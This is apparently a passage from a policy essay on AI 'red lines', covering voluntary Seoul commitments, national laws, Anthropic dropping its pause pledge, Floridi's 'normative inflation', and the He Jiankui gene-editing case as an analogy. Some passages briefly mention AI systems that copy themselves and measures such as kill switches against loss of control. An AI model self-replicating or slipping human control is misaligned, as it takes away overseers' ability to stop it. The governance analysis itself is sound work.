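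The parliamentarians' complaint was reasonable. Test results are published so that people can judge a model before they rely on it, and a report that comes out weeks after the release is too late for that. But the charge of a breach is weaker because the Seoul text set no deadline. The signatories agreed to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, so Google could argue that a late report still counted.

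The letter did not lead to any sanction. Google lost some good publicity and had to answer a few questions from journalists. The sixty signatories did not depend on Google's goodwill in the way a campaign group does, because their legislature could have required companies to publish test results before a release. They could not pass a law by themselves, but their colleagues could reasonably have asked why they were addressing the company instead of the government.

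Companies seem to keep some voluntary promises better than others. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study of earlier pledges in which companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, such as with watermarks, and worst on securing their model weights against theft. Outsiders can see a watermark, but they generally can't see how well a company protects its weights. This fits the second condition, that people must know about a breach, although companies may have done worse on security because it is harder and more expensive than watermarking.

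Independent checks would make it harder for companies to neglect their less visible promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements, so a company that wrote one for publicity may later have to report on it to a regulator.

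### How far governments have turned limits into law

A government that passes a law against a dangerous capability can no longer say the red line is someone else's. Few governments have passed such a law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, with data up to 30 July 2026, covers the European Union and nineteen other places that host no frontier developer, including the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Kenya. Sixteen of the twenty had signed the ministers' statement at Seoul.

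Only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI in the survey were in binding law. The researchers found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 banned a use, such as making sexual images of children, 13 banned an outcome, and 24 banned a capability, meaning something a system is able to do. About half of the bans on uses were binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities, or roughly five across all twenty jurisdictions.

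None of the 127 prohibitions defined a level of capability at which it would take effect. This is probably the clearest measure of how far governments kept their promise at Seoul. Two years after ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds, sixteen of the signatories had apparently not put one into any national prohibition, binding or otherwise. The EU and South Korea require extra risk assessment and reporting for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but those thresholds don't prohibit anyone from building the models.

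The capability limits that exist also differ widely. Emirati ethics documents say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales covers real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. All of these address loss of control over AI, but they share no definition or trigger. The survey found just one prohibition on helping people build weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capability, although both are on the Global Call's list of six.

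A ban also creates little liability if nobody would notice a breach. More than half of the 127 prohibitions (56%) had no provision for detecting breaches. Most of the others left detection to the company or agency being restrained, and only about eight named an independent monitor. The strictest bans were the least likely to cover detection, with 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions naming no way to detect a breach. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office had power to act on what it found.

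The survey leaves out defence, and it leaves out the United States and China, whose governments could most easily stop a leading developer. Because it counts provisions, a short, strict law could add less to the totals than a long, weak guideline. It also records what the rules require, not how officials apply them, and a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

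Preferring bans on uses is reasonable for a government with no frontier developer on its territory, because it can arrest someone for misusing a model far more easily than it can inspect a laboratory in California. But the choice also suits ministers politically, because if a model crosses a capability line that their own law doesn't contain, they can blame the developer or the government that hosts it. Three of the four links in the earlier illustration are then weak, because the government never adopted the line in law, nobody in the country had the job of detecting a breach, and the company responsible is abroad.

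### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

A company that limits its own conduct has fewer people to blame if it breaks the limit. In 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. This was then the most prominent promise of its kind, and the Seoul commitments drew on it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

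Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It kept some measures it would take regardless of what others did, and presented stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous model and would take a relatively cautious developer out of the race. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and its promise was valuable because it did not depend on them. If a company keeps its word only when its rivals do the same, outsiders learn little from its promise about how it will act under pressure, which is when they most need to know.

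The decision is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic made in Seoul. The company agreed there not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and the text makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can answer that the text lets signatories change their approach if they explain why, which it did. But that permission covers how a company meets the commitments, and it is a stretch to read it as allowing a company to make the strictest one conditional.

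The timing probably reduced the damage. If Anthropic had kept the promise until a model reached the threshold and then continued training, critics could have named the model and the day it broke the promise. Because it changed the policy first, they could accuse it only of changing its mind. It also gave a justification, and in the survey experiments on empty threats, a president who cited new information lost little or no support. But many of the people who care about Anthropic's policy are researchers who had read the original promise closely, and they may be harder to satisfy.

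On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported that month. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

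The statement shows that critics can still use a broken commitment against a company nine months later. It is poor evidence of how much the February decision hurt Anthropic, because the complaint about self-improving AI would have stood without it, and because some signatories want faster development and may dislike Anthropic for other reasons. People who were never going to buy the company's products or work there also give up nothing by signing.

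No published poll, sales figure or count of resignations seems to isolate the effect of the decision. Governments kept dealing with Anthropic, and the six that signed the Paris declaration with it in November accepted a new promise from it nine months after it had withdrawn an old one. Anthropic may have lost some trust among safety researchers, who matter to it as recruits, but any such loss would take time to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of the summer's incidents.

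Anthropic took its clearest commercial risk over a red line in 2026 when it kept one, refusing to loosen the terms of its contract with the Department of War, a customer that could take its money elsewhere. The same winter, it gave up its promise to pause, which nobody with comparable power over the company was insisting that it keep.

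## What the idea of red lines loses

Neither the companies that missed the Seoul deadline nor the ministers who had announced it suffered much visible damage. Ignored red lines may instead weaken the ones that others declare later. If officials and executives have watched one declared limit after another go unenforced, they may take the next one less seriously, even when its issuer has never broken a promise and the danger is real.

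### Floridi's argument about inflation

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, made the fullest case for this worry in 2026. He calls the problem *normative inflation*. When a central bank prints money faster than the economy grows, each note buys less. Floridi thinks declarations similarly lose value when governments and institutions issue them faster than they build the means to enforce them. He cites a count of 84 documents containing AI ethics principles by 2019, and governments have since added declarations at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

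A first declaration of red lines can settle what the problem is and give later lawmakers a text to work from, and a second may reinforce it. Floridi expects the tenth or twentieth to add very little. A new declaration can even do harm, because it reminds everyone that the earlier ones led to nothing binding.

He borrows the fable of the boy who cried wolf but changes why the villagers stay at home. In his version the wolf is there every time and the villagers believe the boy, but they have learned that nobody will do anything about it. They have lost their *belief in a response*, meaning an audience's confidence that someone will act when a red line is crossed. A company can likewise fully believe a warning about self-copying AI and still ignore it because it expects no penalty.

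Floridi describes three mechanisms that weaken this belief. The first is attention fatigue, in which people stop reacting to urgent language because every summit is presented as decisive. Such language has been common over the past 15 months. In September 2025, the signatories of the Global Call urged governments to act before it was too late. Six months later, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) described a "pivotal moment" and a governance gap that was becoming a crisis. The Elders are a group of former leaders whose chair, Juan Manuel Santos, had also signed the Global Call. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Guterres asked for a framework to manage AI risk. He asked for it again in November.

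Yet far more speakers raised AI in the UN general debate this September than four years earlier, so governments are not tired of the subject. They may still be tired of declarations about it, and we can't tell that from the number of speeches.

Floridi's second mechanism is legitimacy leakage, in which people who see institutions putting on a show of governing AI become suspicious of other institutions, including ones that have done nothing wrong. Trump's use of an old climate warning against AI researchers looks a little like this, but he doubted the danger and did not complain that earlier declarations lacked enforcement. He would probably have opposed global rules even if every previous summit had succeeded.

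The evidence is better for incentive stagnation, the third mechanism. Companies sign declarations because signing requires almost nothing of them and refusing looks bad, and then they carry on much as before. Several of the Seoul signatories carried on this way without penalty, although the deadline seems to have prompted others to write a safety framework.

Some of this inflation is accidental, since every institution wants to show that it is relevant. Some is deliberate, because companies and states that dislike binding rules can encourage weak declarations and then cite them as proof that governance is under way. Floridi notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether honest disagreement or lobbying has weakened a text.

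He thinks the result can be worse than having no declarations. People outside the field see a lot of activity and assume somebody is in charge, so they become too trusting. Specialists grow cynical, and campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles. If he is right, an opinion poll could find no loss of confidence in red lines even though company lawyers had stopped reading them.

Floridi measures none of this directly. He relies partly on research on false alarms, whose findings are more mixed than he suggests. That research also concerns dangers that failed to arrive, whereas the danger in his argument always arrives.

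His main historical example is the technology industry's attempt to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019, in which he was an adviser. Companies wrote codes of conduct and set up ethics councils, including two at Google, and he admits with regret that none of them really changed what senior executives did. The European Union then passed binding laws on data protection, online platforms and AI. This history shows that voluntary codes were a poor substitute for law, but not that they made law less likely. Their failure may have helped convince legislators that they had to act.

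### Four indicators and the Global Call

Floridi objects to *substitutive* soft law, which takes the place of binding rules, but not to *iterative* soft law, which leads to them step by step. Europe's data protection law, for example, followed decades of non-binding frameworks that shaped its content. In his account, only substitutive soft law produces the crying-wolf effect, but he thinks most international texts on AI are of that kind.

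Iterative and substitutive texts are easier to tell apart afterwards than while diplomats are still drafting them, so Floridi proposes four indicators. An iterative text should have an expiry date or a planned review, a timetable towards a binding instrument, specific duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though even one with all four can fail if politicians lose interest. Floridi judges the UNESCO recommendation and the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts to be substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because its members already review one another's policies.

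He does not discuss the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, but the indicators are easy to apply to it.

| Indicator | Does the Global Call have it? |
|---|---|
| Expiry date or planned review | No. Governments have a deadline, but the signatories set no date for reviewing the Call itself. |
| Timetable towards binding rules | Yes. The signatories want an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, and the organisers describe a treaty. |
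| Specific duties for identifiable actors | Partly. The Call addresses all governments. The organisers' next steps name particular bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, but only suggest what each could do. |
| Monitoring or reporting | Only as a request. The organisers want an international body to verify compliance, and meanwhile they report on their own progress. |

This is a better result than Floridi gives the summit texts, but it makes the Call look stronger than it is. Campaigners can set a timetable for other people without committing themselves to anything, but when ministers put a date in a declaration, their officials have to start planning for it. The indicators are therefore more informative about whatever governments adopt in response.

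The appeal that leaders of more than 20 countries issued in September is fairly strong on monitoring. According to Stanciuc, they asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Those thresholds would effectively be red lines, but states could keep a promise to consider the body without ever creating it. Guterres's proposal in Bridgetown has a one-year timetable. According to Xinhua, he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would be a form of reporting if governments agreed to it.

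Floridi, to his credit, states that he would be wrong if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. That effect is hard to establish, because governments tend to issue declarations on subjects where they can't yet agree on anything stronger. If a subject has many declarations and no treaty, the reason may be that agreement on it is difficult.

At least two cases count somewhat against him. One is the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, which legislators have begun to build into reporting requirements. Soft law has contributed to hard law within about two years, although in national and regional law, not an international agreement.

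The other is autonomous weapons, where officials have repeated the same demand for years. Segerie quotes Guterres telling the Security Council in September 2025 that he wanted a binding ban within a year. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials met in New York a year later and asked states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in November. Governments agreed that month to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding.

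That is slow progress, and Guterres will not get his ban on time. Still, years of unanswered appeals did not stop governments from taking another step. It is unclear whether the appeals helped, since the spread of armed drones gave governments a reason to act anyway.

### Counting ignored lines

A calculation shows when Floridi's fear would be justified. Suppose an audience has no idea how often anyone responds when a red line is breached, so it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). Its first estimate is then 50%. After *n* breaches, *s* of which drew a response, its estimate becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One breach without a response lowers the estimate to 1/3, two lower it to 1/4, and five lower it to 1/7, or about 14%.

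If several governments pass a binding law, with a regulator that can fine companies, an audience that treats all red lines alike will still put the chance of a response to a breach at 14%. A company that reasons this way might risk breaking the law, because five failures by other bodies would have made the governments' threat less credible.

But the audience may notice that the five ignored lines all came from scientists and campaign groups. If it counts breaches separately for issuers that can enforce their lines and issuers that cannot, it has seen none in the first group. It then has no reason to lower its 50% estimate for the new law.

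Many people would be somewhere in between. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 50% chance that power makes a difference. The five ignored breaches are equally likely whether or not it does, so they don't change those odds. The audience's estimate for the law is the average of 14% and 50%, or 32%. The last column of the table shows what each audience expects once the regulator has fined a company for the first breach.

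| How the audience counts | Expects a response before any fine | Expects a response after one fine |
|---|---|---|
| All issuers together | 14% | 25% |
| Unsure whether power matters | 32% | 57% |
| Issuers with and without power separately | 50% | 67% |

A single fine raises the unsure audience's estimate the most, by 25 points. That audience has seen a regulator act and has also become more confident, from 50% to 78%, that power makes a difference. If most people are unsure in this way, a regulator can repair much of the damage from earlier declarations by promptly enforcing its own rule.

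Floridi's view is closest to the middle row. He compares declarations to used cars in a market where buyers can't tell good ones from bad and so pay less for all of them. He expects audiences to discount a declaration more heavily if they see no enforcement behind it, but he doesn't think they will completely separate credible declarations from empty ones.

The comparison with used cars works badly for developers, the people who matter most here. Their lawyers can read a statute and find out whether it contains fines, whereas a car buyer cannot see inside the engine. Developers therefore have good reason to judge red lines backed by law separately from those that are not. A voter who sees only headlines is more likely to treat all red lines alike, and may even include Obama's on Syria. That could make it harder to pass a law, but it should matter less once the law exists.

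The result is less comfortable for governments that adopt a red line and then ignore a breach. If governments had adopted two of the five ignored lines and had the power to enforce them, the careful audience would have to include those two in its count for issuers with power. Its estimate for the new law would then drop from 50% to 25%. Ignored lines declared by scientists who cannot enforce them do not affect that count.

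All of this depends on how real audiences count ignored red lines, and nobody seems to have tested that. A straightforward experiment would be to tell some people about several ignored lines from scientists and others about ignored lines from governments, then ask both groups what they would expect to happen if someone broke a new law. Officials and company staff would be more useful respondents than the general public, though harder to recruit.

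### Whether to stop drawing lines

David Manheim, who works on AI policy and catastrophic risks, argued early in 2026 that people should stop drawing red lines unless they can see a way to get them enforced. He reviewed limits that companies and campaigners had once proposed, such as limits on AI that helps novices make chemical weapons and on agents that act online without close supervision. In his view, widely used products had already crossed most of them. Each time, people argued about definitions after the release, and nothing else changed.

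Manheim compared this to an old joke about a town whose reservoir is running dry. Whenever the water falls below the sign that forbids further drinking, the town moves the sign down five feet. He feared that if a chemical attack made possible by AI killed dozens of people, the public would treat it as one more crossed line, though it should have been impossible to explain away. He does support lines with political force behind them, but most of all he wants governments to be able to monitor AI systems and shut them down, even if they don't yet decide to do so.

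Manheim's criticism is strongest where companies named the limit, since they could have kept to it. It is less convincing about the chemical attack. Dozens of deaths would shock people whether or not they had heard of ten earlier red lines, most of which newspapers never reported. His own proposal is also a demand on governments from someone with no power over them. If they ignore it, it will be another unanswered warning, but that is hardly a reason for him not to have made it.

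Karl von Wendt, whose earlier discussion of red lines Manheim had used as an example, replied that nobody gives up on criminal law because someone has committed a murder. This is true, but police usually investigate murders, while the bodies that declare AI red lines cannot enforce them. A better argument for keeping red lines is that if scientists stop saying where the limits should be, legislators who want to act after a disaster will have no agreed text to start from.

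Segerie, who helped lead the Global Call, defended it online against critics who wanted to know what the lines were. He said even the core team had been unsure how to word them, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He also thought that putting a specific line in the text would probably have killed the project. He accepted that the next step was to push for concrete lines, and he had just held a workshop to choose priorities.

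Segerie also argued that a threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. His example was a rule that a plane or nuclear plant may have no more than a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. Regulators could have picked a number ten times higher or lower, but it matters more that they picked one. He wanted a technical body to work out the details for AI and update them as the science changed. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI capabilities improve too smoothly for any line to be natural, but it assumes a regulator, which aviation has had for a long time.

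Segerie's evidence that the campaign worked is mostly about attention. He counted 300 media mentions and reported that nearly all Security Council members favoured regulation or red lines when they debated AI in September 2025. He called the coverage "pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". Manheim would disagree with that last clause more than with anything else Segerie wrote, because he thinks a policy that nobody carries out makes the next attempt harder.

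Segerie's argument is stronger than Manheim's for a first appeal. Most of the diplomats he hoped to reach had probably never considered a specific AI red line, so the idea had little credibility with them to lose. Floridi also accepts that early declarations can help, and the signatories did not draw a line that anyone could cross. Manheim's case becomes stronger if the deadline passes and the organisers simply put a later year in the same text, which would look a lot like moving a red line after someone had crossed it.

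### The line that He Jiankui crossed

Scientists working on human gene editing have already seen someone publicly cross a line they had set. In December 2015, the national academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on the subject in Washington. The most disputed topic was germline editing, which makes heritable changes to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), called any clinical use of it irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad consensus in society. It also set a clear limit for laboratories, which was that nobody should use an edited embryo to establish a pregnancy.

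The organisers could not punish anyone, and they acknowledged that regulation was up to each country. By Floridi's indicators, their statement was mostly substitutive. They wanted regular reviews and asked the academies to set up a continuing forum, but they set no timetable for binding rules and made no provision for monitoring.

Six months later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui secretly began assembling a team to do what the statement had ruled out. Chinese investigators, quoted in *Making sense of it all*, reported that he used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so his team had others take the blood tests in their place. The team disabled the gene CCR5 to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in November 2018, and the news broke just before the second summit, in Hong Kong.

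The scientists' line had failed to prevent the experiment. Within days, the summit's organisers condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They called it irresponsible, said it had violated international norms, and asked for an independent check on whether the claim was true. Scientists in China and abroad also condemned it. Several prominent ones, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of the editing technique, called in *Nature* for a moratorium, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

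The body that punished He Jiankui had not drawn the red line. *Human genome editing* reports that on 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, not of violating a summit's declaration. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out that similar conduct could have brought up to 10 years in prison in Britain or 20 in France.

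China then tightened its law. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes a new article in the 2020 Civil Code that requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and not to endanger health or offend morals. In March 2021, an amendment to the criminal law made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific offence, so prosecutors would no longer have to rely on a defendant's lack of a medical licence.

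The organisers slightly loosened their own position. In 2018 they still called clinical use irresponsible, but they added that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. They also dropped the condition of broad consensus in society, asking only for "attention to societal effects", and expected countries to reach different conclusions. They attributed the change to three years of scientific progress, and the 2015 statement had allowed for revision. But the timing was odd, because someone had ignored the earlier wording only days before.

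Overall, the norm grew stronger, at least in the country where it was breached. The issuers also kept their standing. The academies held a third summit, in London in 2023, and its organisers still described heritable editing as unacceptable.

The 2015 statement's part in this is less certain. China already had guidelines against editing embryos for reproduction, and its prosecutors might have acted against forged ethics papers whatever foreign academies had said. The statement did give critics a standard to cite immediately, and it made it hard for He Jiankui to claim that scientists had never objected. The case is good evidence that a line declared by a body that cannot enforce it can be stronger after someone crosses it, but only weak evidence that declaring the line caused this.

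### When norms survive a violation

Political scientists have studied why some international norms survive a violation and others don't. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish between arguments over whether a norm applies to a particular case and arguments over whether the norm is right. They expect arguments over whether a norm is right to weaken it. Arguments over whether it applies can strengthen it, because people who argue about what a rule covers usually accept the rule.

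Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn focus more on punishment. In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), they argue that a norm is in danger when some actors break it and neither a central authority nor the norm's powerful supporters punish them. Others then learn that they can do the same, and the violations may spread until the norm is gone.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies was unlikely to weaken after He Jiankui broke it. Few scientists argued that he had been right to go ahead, and a court sentenced him to prison about 13 months after his experiment became public, so anyone tempted to copy him knew they might be jailed too.

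AI red lines do reasonably well on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test and badly on Panke and Petersohn's. The dispute over self-replication has mostly been about whether particular experiments count, which should do the red line little harm and might lead to a better definition. Even Trump, who objected to international control, did not tell the General Assembly that AI should be free to copy itself. Anthropic's advice to prepare for replicators that are here to stay threatens the norm more, because it implies that preventing them may no longer be realistic.

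There is little evidence that anyone has been punished for crossing the red lines. The researchers who showed that AI systems can replicate were testing for a danger and had no obvious reason to expect a penalty, but developers also kept releasing more capable models without being penalized. Panke and Petersohn's argument implies that this will encourage others to cross the lines. Floridi makes much the same prediction, but he blames the number of declarations, while Panke and Petersohn would blame the lack of anyone willing to enforce them. On their account, asking scientists to issue fewer statements would not help much.

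Floridi thinks soft law on data protection became binding because there was a dominant regulator, a specific triggering event and a clearly bounded subject. China's response to the gene-edited babies had all three. AI as a whole is far too broad to meet the third condition, but a ban on helping people make biological weapons is narrow enough. Floridi accepts that rival powers could agree on such narrow limits.

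A regulator that would act against an AI developer is harder to find. He Jiankui worked in secret and broke the rules of a government that gained nothing from protecting him. A developer that crossed an AI red line might do so openly, backed by billions of dollars, in a country whose president has said of AI that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in".
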